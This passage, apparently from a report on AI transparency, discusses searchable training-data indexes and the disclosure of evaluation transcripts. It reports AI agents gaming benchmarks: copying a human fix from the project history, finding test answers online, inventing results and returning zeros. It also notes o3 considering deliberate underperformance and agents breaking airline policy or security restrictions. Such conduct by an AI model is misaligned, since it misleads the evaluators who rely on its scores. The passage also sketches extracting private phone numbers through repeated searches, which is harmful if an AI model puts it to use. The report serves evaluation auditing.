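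The infini-gram study gives a rough idea of how long a chance match can be. The researchers took human-written documents that were not in a dataset of 360 billion tokens and measured, at each point, the longest run of preceding tokens that appeared somewhere in the dataset. The median was six tokens, or about four or five words, and a larger dataset would produce longer runs. A single six-word match of the kind discussed in the newspaper case is therefore weak evidence that an article is in the data, although a 40-word match would be strong evidence.

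A better test for a whole text is to count how much of it matches. Xu and colleagues did this to check whether questions from 24 AI tests had leaked onto the web. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared in the data. In one large web dataset, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, were dirty. About 1% to 3% of dirty questions were false alarms, mostly very short ones such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" A novelist could apply the same rule to each chapter of a book.

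### What exact search misses

The main weakness of exact search is rewording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

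Repeated documents inflate the match counts. In one part of the Apertus data, about 68% of the documents were duplicates because the dataset's makers had deliberately added up to eight copies of good pages. Eight matches for a phrase may therefore all come from a single page. The service should report the number of distinct documents as well as the number of matches.

A search can also fail because the developer removed the text before training. Apertus's developers removed copyrighted material they had identified and data from sites that had opted out of AI crawling. They also replaced the email addresses they detected with markers, so searching for an address could find nothing even if the rest of the page is in the data. An index of the final training data does not include text that a developer collected and later discarded, which may matter to someone who objects to the collection itself.

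Synthetic data are harder to trace. If one model reads a novel and writes a thousand summaries and quizzes about it, a second model can learn the plot from those without training on the novel. A search of the second model's data for sentences from the novel might find nothing. The developer would need to record which model generated the synthetic text and what that model had read.

None of these indexes supports image search. A photographer could search for a caption or web address, but would miss copies with different captions. Finding the picture itself requires software that compares visual features.

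### Searching by meaning

Software can find reworded text by converting each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used this method to search Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates" of test questions, which are training items that teach a model to solve a question without repeating its wording. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were real duplicates.

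They found at least one such duplicate for every question in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of harder programming problems. The standard methods developers use to remove test questions work badly on these duplicates, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

The extra matches come with more errors. The researchers checked the language model's judgments by hand and found that it had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. It had also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training item covered only part of the test question or the reverse. False alarms are a serious problem because real duplicates are rare, at an estimated 4 or so in 10,000 items. A judge that read all 10,000 and wrongly accepted 5.5% of the non-duplicates could produce about 550 false alarms. The researchers reduced this problem by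 judging only the closest matches and having a stronger model check those the first model accepted.

Searching by meaning also takes much more computation. Converting 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings took about two days on eight advanced AI chips, and that text included only 1% of the data from the main stage of training, plus all the data from later stages. At the same speed, the 46 terabytes that Xu and colleagues indexed would take almost a year. An auditor could start with exact search, then use embeddings on a sample or on the most relevant datasets.

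Both kinds of search depend on access to the data. Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's training datasets. Ai2 had reported its model's score on that test and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could not have confirmed the error so directly if the data had been secret.

### The list of works in Bartz v. Anthropic

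The authors who sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, needed a much simpler search. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). A judge found in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was not illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired the pirated copies (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and the court gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

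The authors therefore needed to know what Anthropic had downloaded, because a search of its training data could have missed books that it downloaded but never used for training.

The plaintiffs' lawyers compiled the list of eligible works, as Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* explains. (Writer Beware is a blog that advises authors.) The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* gives most of these figures:

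| | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Files downloaded | 7 million |
| Duplicate files | 3 million |
| Works in languages other than English | 2.5 million |
| Others left out (by subtraction) | 1 million |
| Works on the list | 482,460 |

To qualify under the definition in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a book needed a timely registration with the US Copyright Office and either an ISBN, the standard number publishers assign to each edition, or an ASIN, Amazon's product code. These identifiers make it possible to connect a pirated file to a particular book and its owner. But the hardback, paperback and electronic editions of a novel usually have different ISBNs, so an author who searched for the paperback's number might not find a listing for the hardback.

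The website also let authors search by title, author or publisher, one term at a time. Copyright Alliance's *Top 5 Things You Need to Know About Participating* lists an email address for people who had trouble searching and another for those with many works to claim. For each listed book, the website supplied the registration number that the claim form required. The settlement's administrators sent notices directly to rights holders by the end of November 2025, so authors did not have to know about the website.

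By 19 March 2026, rights holders had claimed 264,809 works, about 55% of the list. The deadline was 30 March, and the final total was 440,490 works, or 91.3%, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. The usual claim rate in class actions is around 10%.

The search page probably deserves only part of the credit. A payment of $3,000 per book is a strong incentive, and publishers could claim whole catalogues. The claim rate also counts works rather than people, so it includes a novel claimed by its publisher even if the author never heard about the settlement. Still, the page let authors get a clear answer to one question without having to hire an expert or understand how a language model works.

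The list was much less useful to authors who were not on it. An Italian novelist who found no match could not tell whether Anthropic had never downloaded the book or had downloaded it but owed nothing for it under the settlement. The pirate collections held roughly four million distinct works, so the list covers only about 12% of them. The lawyers could have included the others, marked "downloaded but not eligible", with the reason. At 200 bytes per work, the complete catalogue would take up less than a gigabyte.

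This omission may become permanent. The Authors Guild reports that the settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the original pirated files. That is a reasonable demand from authors, but it will make errors in the list harder to check. Anthropic could destroy the files and still keep a catalogue of their titles, identifiers and hashes.

### A query service for closed training data

A developer could offer a similar search page for its training data without publishing the data. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has all the training data. OpenAI, a closed developer, already checks ChatGPT's output against an index of selected training passages.

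The storage and computing time needed for a searchable index seem manageable. Fifteen trillion tokens of web text take up about 58 terabytes. If the developer used infini-gram mini, the index would fill about 25 terabytes and take roughly two months to build on one large machine, or a day on 75 of them. The developer would have to keep the index private, because anyone who had a copy could rebuild the full text from it.

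People could also extract text through the search page. Suppose the data contain a woman's name followed by her ten-digit phone number. Someone who can search for any string could try the name followed by each of the ten possible first digits, keep the one that matches, and move on to the second digit. Finding the full number this way would take at most 100 searches, while guessing all ten digits at once could take up to ten billion.

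The same method works on articles. The public infini-gram service can return every token that follows a phrase in the data in about 0.2 seconds. A user who knew an article's distinctive opening could therefore recover the next 1,000 tokens in about three minutes. This does little harm with open data. A closed developer would presumably answer searches with only "yes" or "no", but a user could have a language model guess the next word and check each guess with a search. If that took five guesses per word, an 800-word article would require 4,000 searches.

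A limit of 20 searches a day would stretch this to 200 days, but someone with 200 accounts could still finish in one day. Requiring long searches doesn't solve the problem either, because a user who has 49 words of an article can guess the fiftieth. It would be safer to accept only whole documents of at least 500 words and report how much of the text was found as a broad range, such as "under 20%", "20% to 80%" or "over 80%". One correct guess would then rarely change the answer. A user could still prepare a document right at the 80% boundary, so the service should also refuse long series of nearly identical documents.

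These limits would make the service useless for someone checking a phone number, and far too slow for a newspaper with a million articles. The newspaper could instead prove that it owns the articles, submit them all at once and receive a table of results. A person worried about private information could prove their identity and ask the developer to search for specific details. Both routes would need staff, as the settlement did.

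As with the lists of crawled websites, the risk of lawsuits is probably a bigger obstacle to disclosure than leakage is. After Anthropic's settlement of about $3,000 per book, few developers are likely to disclose voluntarily, so a court or legislature would probably have to require it.

### Checking that the index is complete

The service would be worse than useless if the developer left its most controversial dataset out of the index, because it would give authors false assurances. When the training data is open, outsiders can check whether the index is missing text. infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists 3,163,901,920 documents and about 4.61 trillion tokens for the largest OLMo 2 model, and anyone can compare these figures with the data that Ai2 published. The Apertus researchers state that their index covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used in training, so users know that a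 search with no results leaves over 40% of the data unchecked.

Outsiders can check a closed model's training-data index against the model's output. If the model reproduces 200 words of a novel without web access and the search service finds no part of the passage, the index is probably incomplete. This test can expose some omissions, but it cannot show that the index is complete, because models never reproduce most of their training data.

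Before training, the developer could compute a hash of every data file and deposit the list of hashes with a regulator. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could later confirm that the index contains the same files. This would prevent the developer from quietly removing a dataset from the index after someone sues, but not from leaving it off the original list.

The auditor could catch that by picking random passages from the record of what the model processed during training and searching for each one in the index. If the developer had hidden half a million books of 100,000 tokens each, they would make up 50 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of 15 trillion. A sample of 300 random passages would miss all of them more than a third of the time, but a sample of 1,000 would do so only about 4% of the time. Searching for 1,000 short passages would take less than an hour.

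The training record could be false. The auditor could test it by repeating a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the partly trained model, using the recorded data, and comparing the result with the next saved copy. If the developer had used other data for that stretch, the two should differ by more than the small variations that computers normally introduce. The auditor should choose the stretch at random after the developer has handed over the record, and repeat the test at several stages, since developers often change the mix of data during training.

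## Transcripts of AI evaluations

A searchable index of training data can show whether a test's questions leaked to a model beforehand, but not how the model answered them. Outsiders need the evaluation transcripts, the step-by-step records behind the score, to see how it answered, but they usually get only the score.

A score can be hard to interpret even on a simple test. Researchers have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the software they used to run the test. Scores are even less informative for AI agents, which may take hundreds of actions before a grader marks the result right or wrong.

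### What one transcript contains

Inspect is free evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The table uses an invented run to show the kinds of information Inspect records.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix a calendar program that gives wrong dates in leap years |
| Model | Model 5.0, version of 3 March |
| Settings | Temperature (randomness) 1.0; at most 100 messages; access to a command line |
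| Messages 1 to 6 | The instructions, then two failed attempts at a fix |
| Tool call, message 7 | The agent lists the project's history, including changes made after the bug |
| Tool output, message 8 | The history contains the human programmers' own fix |
| Messages 9 and 10 | The agent copies the fix and reports that it has finished |
| Scorer output | All 12 tests pass; score 1 |
| Errors | One command timed out at message 4 |

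The agent gets full marks, but the run is poor evidence that it can fix bugs by itself. Real agents have taken the same shortcut, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*.

An Inspect log holds all the runs from one evaluation. Its header gives the task, model, settings, overall scores and whether the evaluation finished, and each run has its own entry. Logs can reach several gigabytes, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, but the software can read the header or a short summary of each run without loading the whole log. An outsider could quickly list every run that ended in an error and open only those.

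Much of an agent log's size comes from repetition, because an agent typically resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each of 100 steps adds one message, a log that stores every request in full holds 5,050 messages instead of 100. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the file better, which makes typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

Inspect also writes a log when an evaluation crashes, and a retry creates a new file instead of overwriting the old one. A complete folder of logs would therefore show whether a developer had run a test five times and reported only the best result. The developer could delete the other four files, so outsiders would need a separate record of how many evaluations it started.

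No analysis tool can recover what the software never recorded, and *Transect* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own tool for reading Inspect logs. The instructions are especially important because, without them, a reader cannot tell whether the agent in the table was allowed to look at the project's history.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The largest published collection of evaluation transcripts comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project based at Princeton University. The project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), describes 21,730 runs of agents built on nine models, across nine benchmarks (standard tests) in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. The researchers published all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. Even if nine-tenths of that is repetition,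 one person reading full-time would need about six years to read the rest.

They therefore had a language model look for particular behaviours in 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. It found problems that the scores did not reveal:

| Benchmark | What the agent should do | What some transcripts showed |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Answer questions by searching the web | In eight cases, the agent found the test's answer online |
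| CORE-Bench | Run a scientific paper's code and report the results | Agents guessed the results or typed in invented values |
| SciCode | Write scientific programs | An agent returned a grid of zeros instead of calculating the values |
| TAU-bench Airline | Help airline customers | An agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget |

Not all eight AssistantBench cases should count as cheating. One agent had to find the closest place to eat near a park in Connecticut that was open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. It came across a copy of the test that gave the answer as McDonald's, then searched for the restaurant's opening hours to confirm it. Another agent found an answer in a summary of a research paper and decided not to use it. A reader has to see what an agent did after finding an answer before deciding whether its score is fair.

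Other problems made agents look worse than they were. On three of the benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. When a company's servers received too many requests and refused some, some agents failed without reporting an error, and the grader recorded a wrong answer. The researchers could not tell how many of these agents would otherwise have succeeded.

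The most serious error was in an agent that came with TAU-bench. Its prompt included worked examples, some of which were real test questions. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending $1,000 running the agent, and they excluded its results from their comparison. Without the transcripts, they might have published inflated scores.

Kirgis and colleagues later examined TAU-bench Airline with 13 models and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine tasks had a reference answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. They scored agents on how often they would succeed at a task five times in a row. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

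These averages correspond to 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the 25 sound ones, so agents almost never passed a faulty task consistently. The corrected average may still be slightly too high, because the researchers began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to notice faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them.

They also found that agents with similar scores could behave very differently. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but customers were roughly four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy. An airline choosing between them would care about that difference but could not learn about it from the scores.

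### Searching transcripts with a language model

Both studies used Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce. It works roughly like this:

1. The user loads the transcripts. Each run in an Inspect log becomes one record, with its score and other details attached, as Transluce explains.
2. The user asks a question in plain words, such as why a new model does worse than the old one.
3. Docent turns the question into a plan, which the user can read and edit. The plan can first select certain runs, for instance those on tasks where the new model's score fell.
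4. A language model reads each selected transcript and answers a specific question about it. One example in Transluce's *Analysis Plans* is whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist.
5. The model groups the answers, for example by the cause of the failure.
6. The user opens the transcripts behind the labels and checks them.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* is a similar tool that works directly with Inspect logs. Labels are easier to check when they point to particular messages. In an example from *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), the label "partial refusal" comes with a note that the agent refused at message 3 but continued at message 7, so a reader can confirm it by opening those two messages. Some questions don't need a language model. For example, software can find agents that tried to use a missing program by searching the command-line output for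 "command not found".

Kapoor and colleagues had people check some of the labels that Docent produced:

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Labels checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Failing to follow instructions | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench | Checking its own work | 31 | 100% |
| TAU-bench | Failing to follow instructions | 36 | 94% |

The precision is good, but the samples are small. Even 31 correct labels out of 31 are compatible with a true error rate of about 9%. The researchers did not measure recall, so agents may have found the test's answer in more than eight cases.

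Two language models' labels on one AssistantBench question had an agreement score of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests the question was clear, but two models can make the same mistake, so people still need to read some transcripts.

Estimating recall requires reading a random sample of the transcripts that the tool did not label, much as document reviewers check a sample of the documents they discarded. At 35 minutes each, reading 150 transcripts would take one person more than two weeks of full-time work. That is a lot for a volunteer but very little for a company that spends millions on a model.

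Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people check the labels on transcripts that nobody used to refine the question. Otherwise, the question may work well only on the examples its writer had already seen. They also point out that the purpose determines which errors are acceptable. If an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, false alarms are easy to dismiss, but the search fails if it misses the one real case.

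The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government evaluator, has also used AI tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

### A shared format for results

Evaluation results from different sources are hard to compare when everyone reports them differently. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for these results. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes how contributors can also send their scores to a model's page on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, with a link back to the full record.

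Each record must identify the model, the test, the source of the result and the software that produced it. It must also give the score and explain how to read it, for instance whether lower is better. The settings, the margin of error and the file of individual runs are optional. Contributors must state when they created the record, but need not state when the test was run.

The lenient rules let the project include old results that would fail a stricter standard. By May 2026 the database held over 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. But about 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, so the total probably depends more on how much the project has gathered from papers than on how many developers have adopted the format.

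Contributors mostly leave the optional fields empty, as in the EU's database of moderation decisions. The name of the service that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of results, even though different services can get different answers from the same model. Developers who use Inspect have little excuse for such gaps, since a converter fills in many of the fields from the log.

The optional file of individual runs is the most valuable part. Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests and compared the results question by question. On one reasoning test, the published answers from the Pythia models were blank and had been scored zero, but the same models produced text in the rerun. Someone who saw only the average would have concluded that the models were bad at reasoning. A record that includes this file can also give its row count and hash, so a recipient can detect missing or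 altered rows.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used this database to audit public reporting. It found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of a few basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as temperature and maximum answer length. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in on average, and the developers' records had none.

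That comparison is probably a little unfair to developers, because other people entered many of the results and may have copied a score from a developer's announcement without looking for the settings elsewhere. But Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the combinations had results from only one party, so readers usually have no second result to compare with the developer's.

### What system cards leave out

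Most of what developers disclose about their own testing is in system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. A card typically describes the tests, gives summary figures and quotes selected passages from transcripts, but it usually does not include the full transcripts.

Suppose a system card reports that an agent tried to get around a security restriction in 0.5% of 2,000 runs (ten runs), and quotes from one of them. Readers can't tell whether the other nine were worse, how the developer found the ten, or how many it missed. The developer could answer most of these questions by releasing the ten full transcripts, the exact question it used to find them, and a random sample of the other 1,990.

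System cards are still useful because they cover tests that outsiders could not have run, often on versions of a model that nobody else has used, and sometimes include results that embarrass the developer. But readers have to trust the developer's labels and choice of passages, much as courts had to trust validation studies that TrueAllele's maker helped write. Kirgis and colleagues think developers should release the logs with every new model by default, restricting access where necessary.

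### Reasons for withholding transcripts, and partial releases

Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to object that releasing transcripts would spoil the tests, reveal trade secrets or violate privacy. Transcripts may also contain dangerous material, such as working instructions for a cyberattack.

The worry that published transcripts will spoil tests is justified. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one agent searching for an answer found the exact question it was working on in a web page from AgentRewardBench, a public collection of transcripts from earlier agents. If a transcript includes the correct answer, a future model could find it online or learn it in training.

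A developer could wait to release the transcripts until it stops using the test. This is a good solution for ordinary coding or science questions if the developer commits to a date. It works less well for transcripts containing instructions that will still be dangerous in two years, and it comes too late for a customer or regulator deciding whether to trust a model today.

For dangerous tests, the developer could publish a table with one row per run, giving the task number, score, length, and any errors or labels, but none of the text. Inspect already lets users load a log without its messages, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*. Outsiders could still use such a table to find suspicious tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found their first ones in TAU-bench by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, which requires only the scores.

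A small random sample of transcripts can expose a large share of a test's tasks. If a test has 500 tasks with ten attempts at each, a random 200 of the 5,000 transcripts is 4% of the runs, but it would expose about 168 tasks, or a third of the test. If the developer instead released all ten attempts at 20 random tasks, outsiders would still get 200 transcripts, and the developer would have to replace only 20 tasks. The estimates would be less precise, because attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. But if half the tasks were faulty, as in TAU-bench Airline, a sample of 20 would almost certainly reveal a serious problem. An outsider should choose the sample after the developer has fixed the list of runs.

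Named evaluators could see much more than the public. They could read whole transcripts under a confidentiality agreement and report how many scores they considered wrong. If the developer chooses the evaluators, it could stop inviting those who criticise it. A regulator or an independent body could choose them instead, and the agreement should let evaluators publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

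The model's written reasoning is the hardest part to release, because competitors could use it to train their own models. A developer could remove it and release the commands, the tool outputs and the scorer's decision. In the calendar example, readers would still see the agent copy the human programmers' fix. But they would miss cases like one that Kirgis and colleagues describe, in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test and then answered honestly. Without the reasoning, that run would look the same as one in which o3 never considered doing badly.

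Evaluators could send their questions to the developer, which would run them over the full reasoning on its own computers and return the labels with short quotations. The evaluators would also need to read a random sample of the reasoning in an inspection environment, including reasoning from runs with no label.
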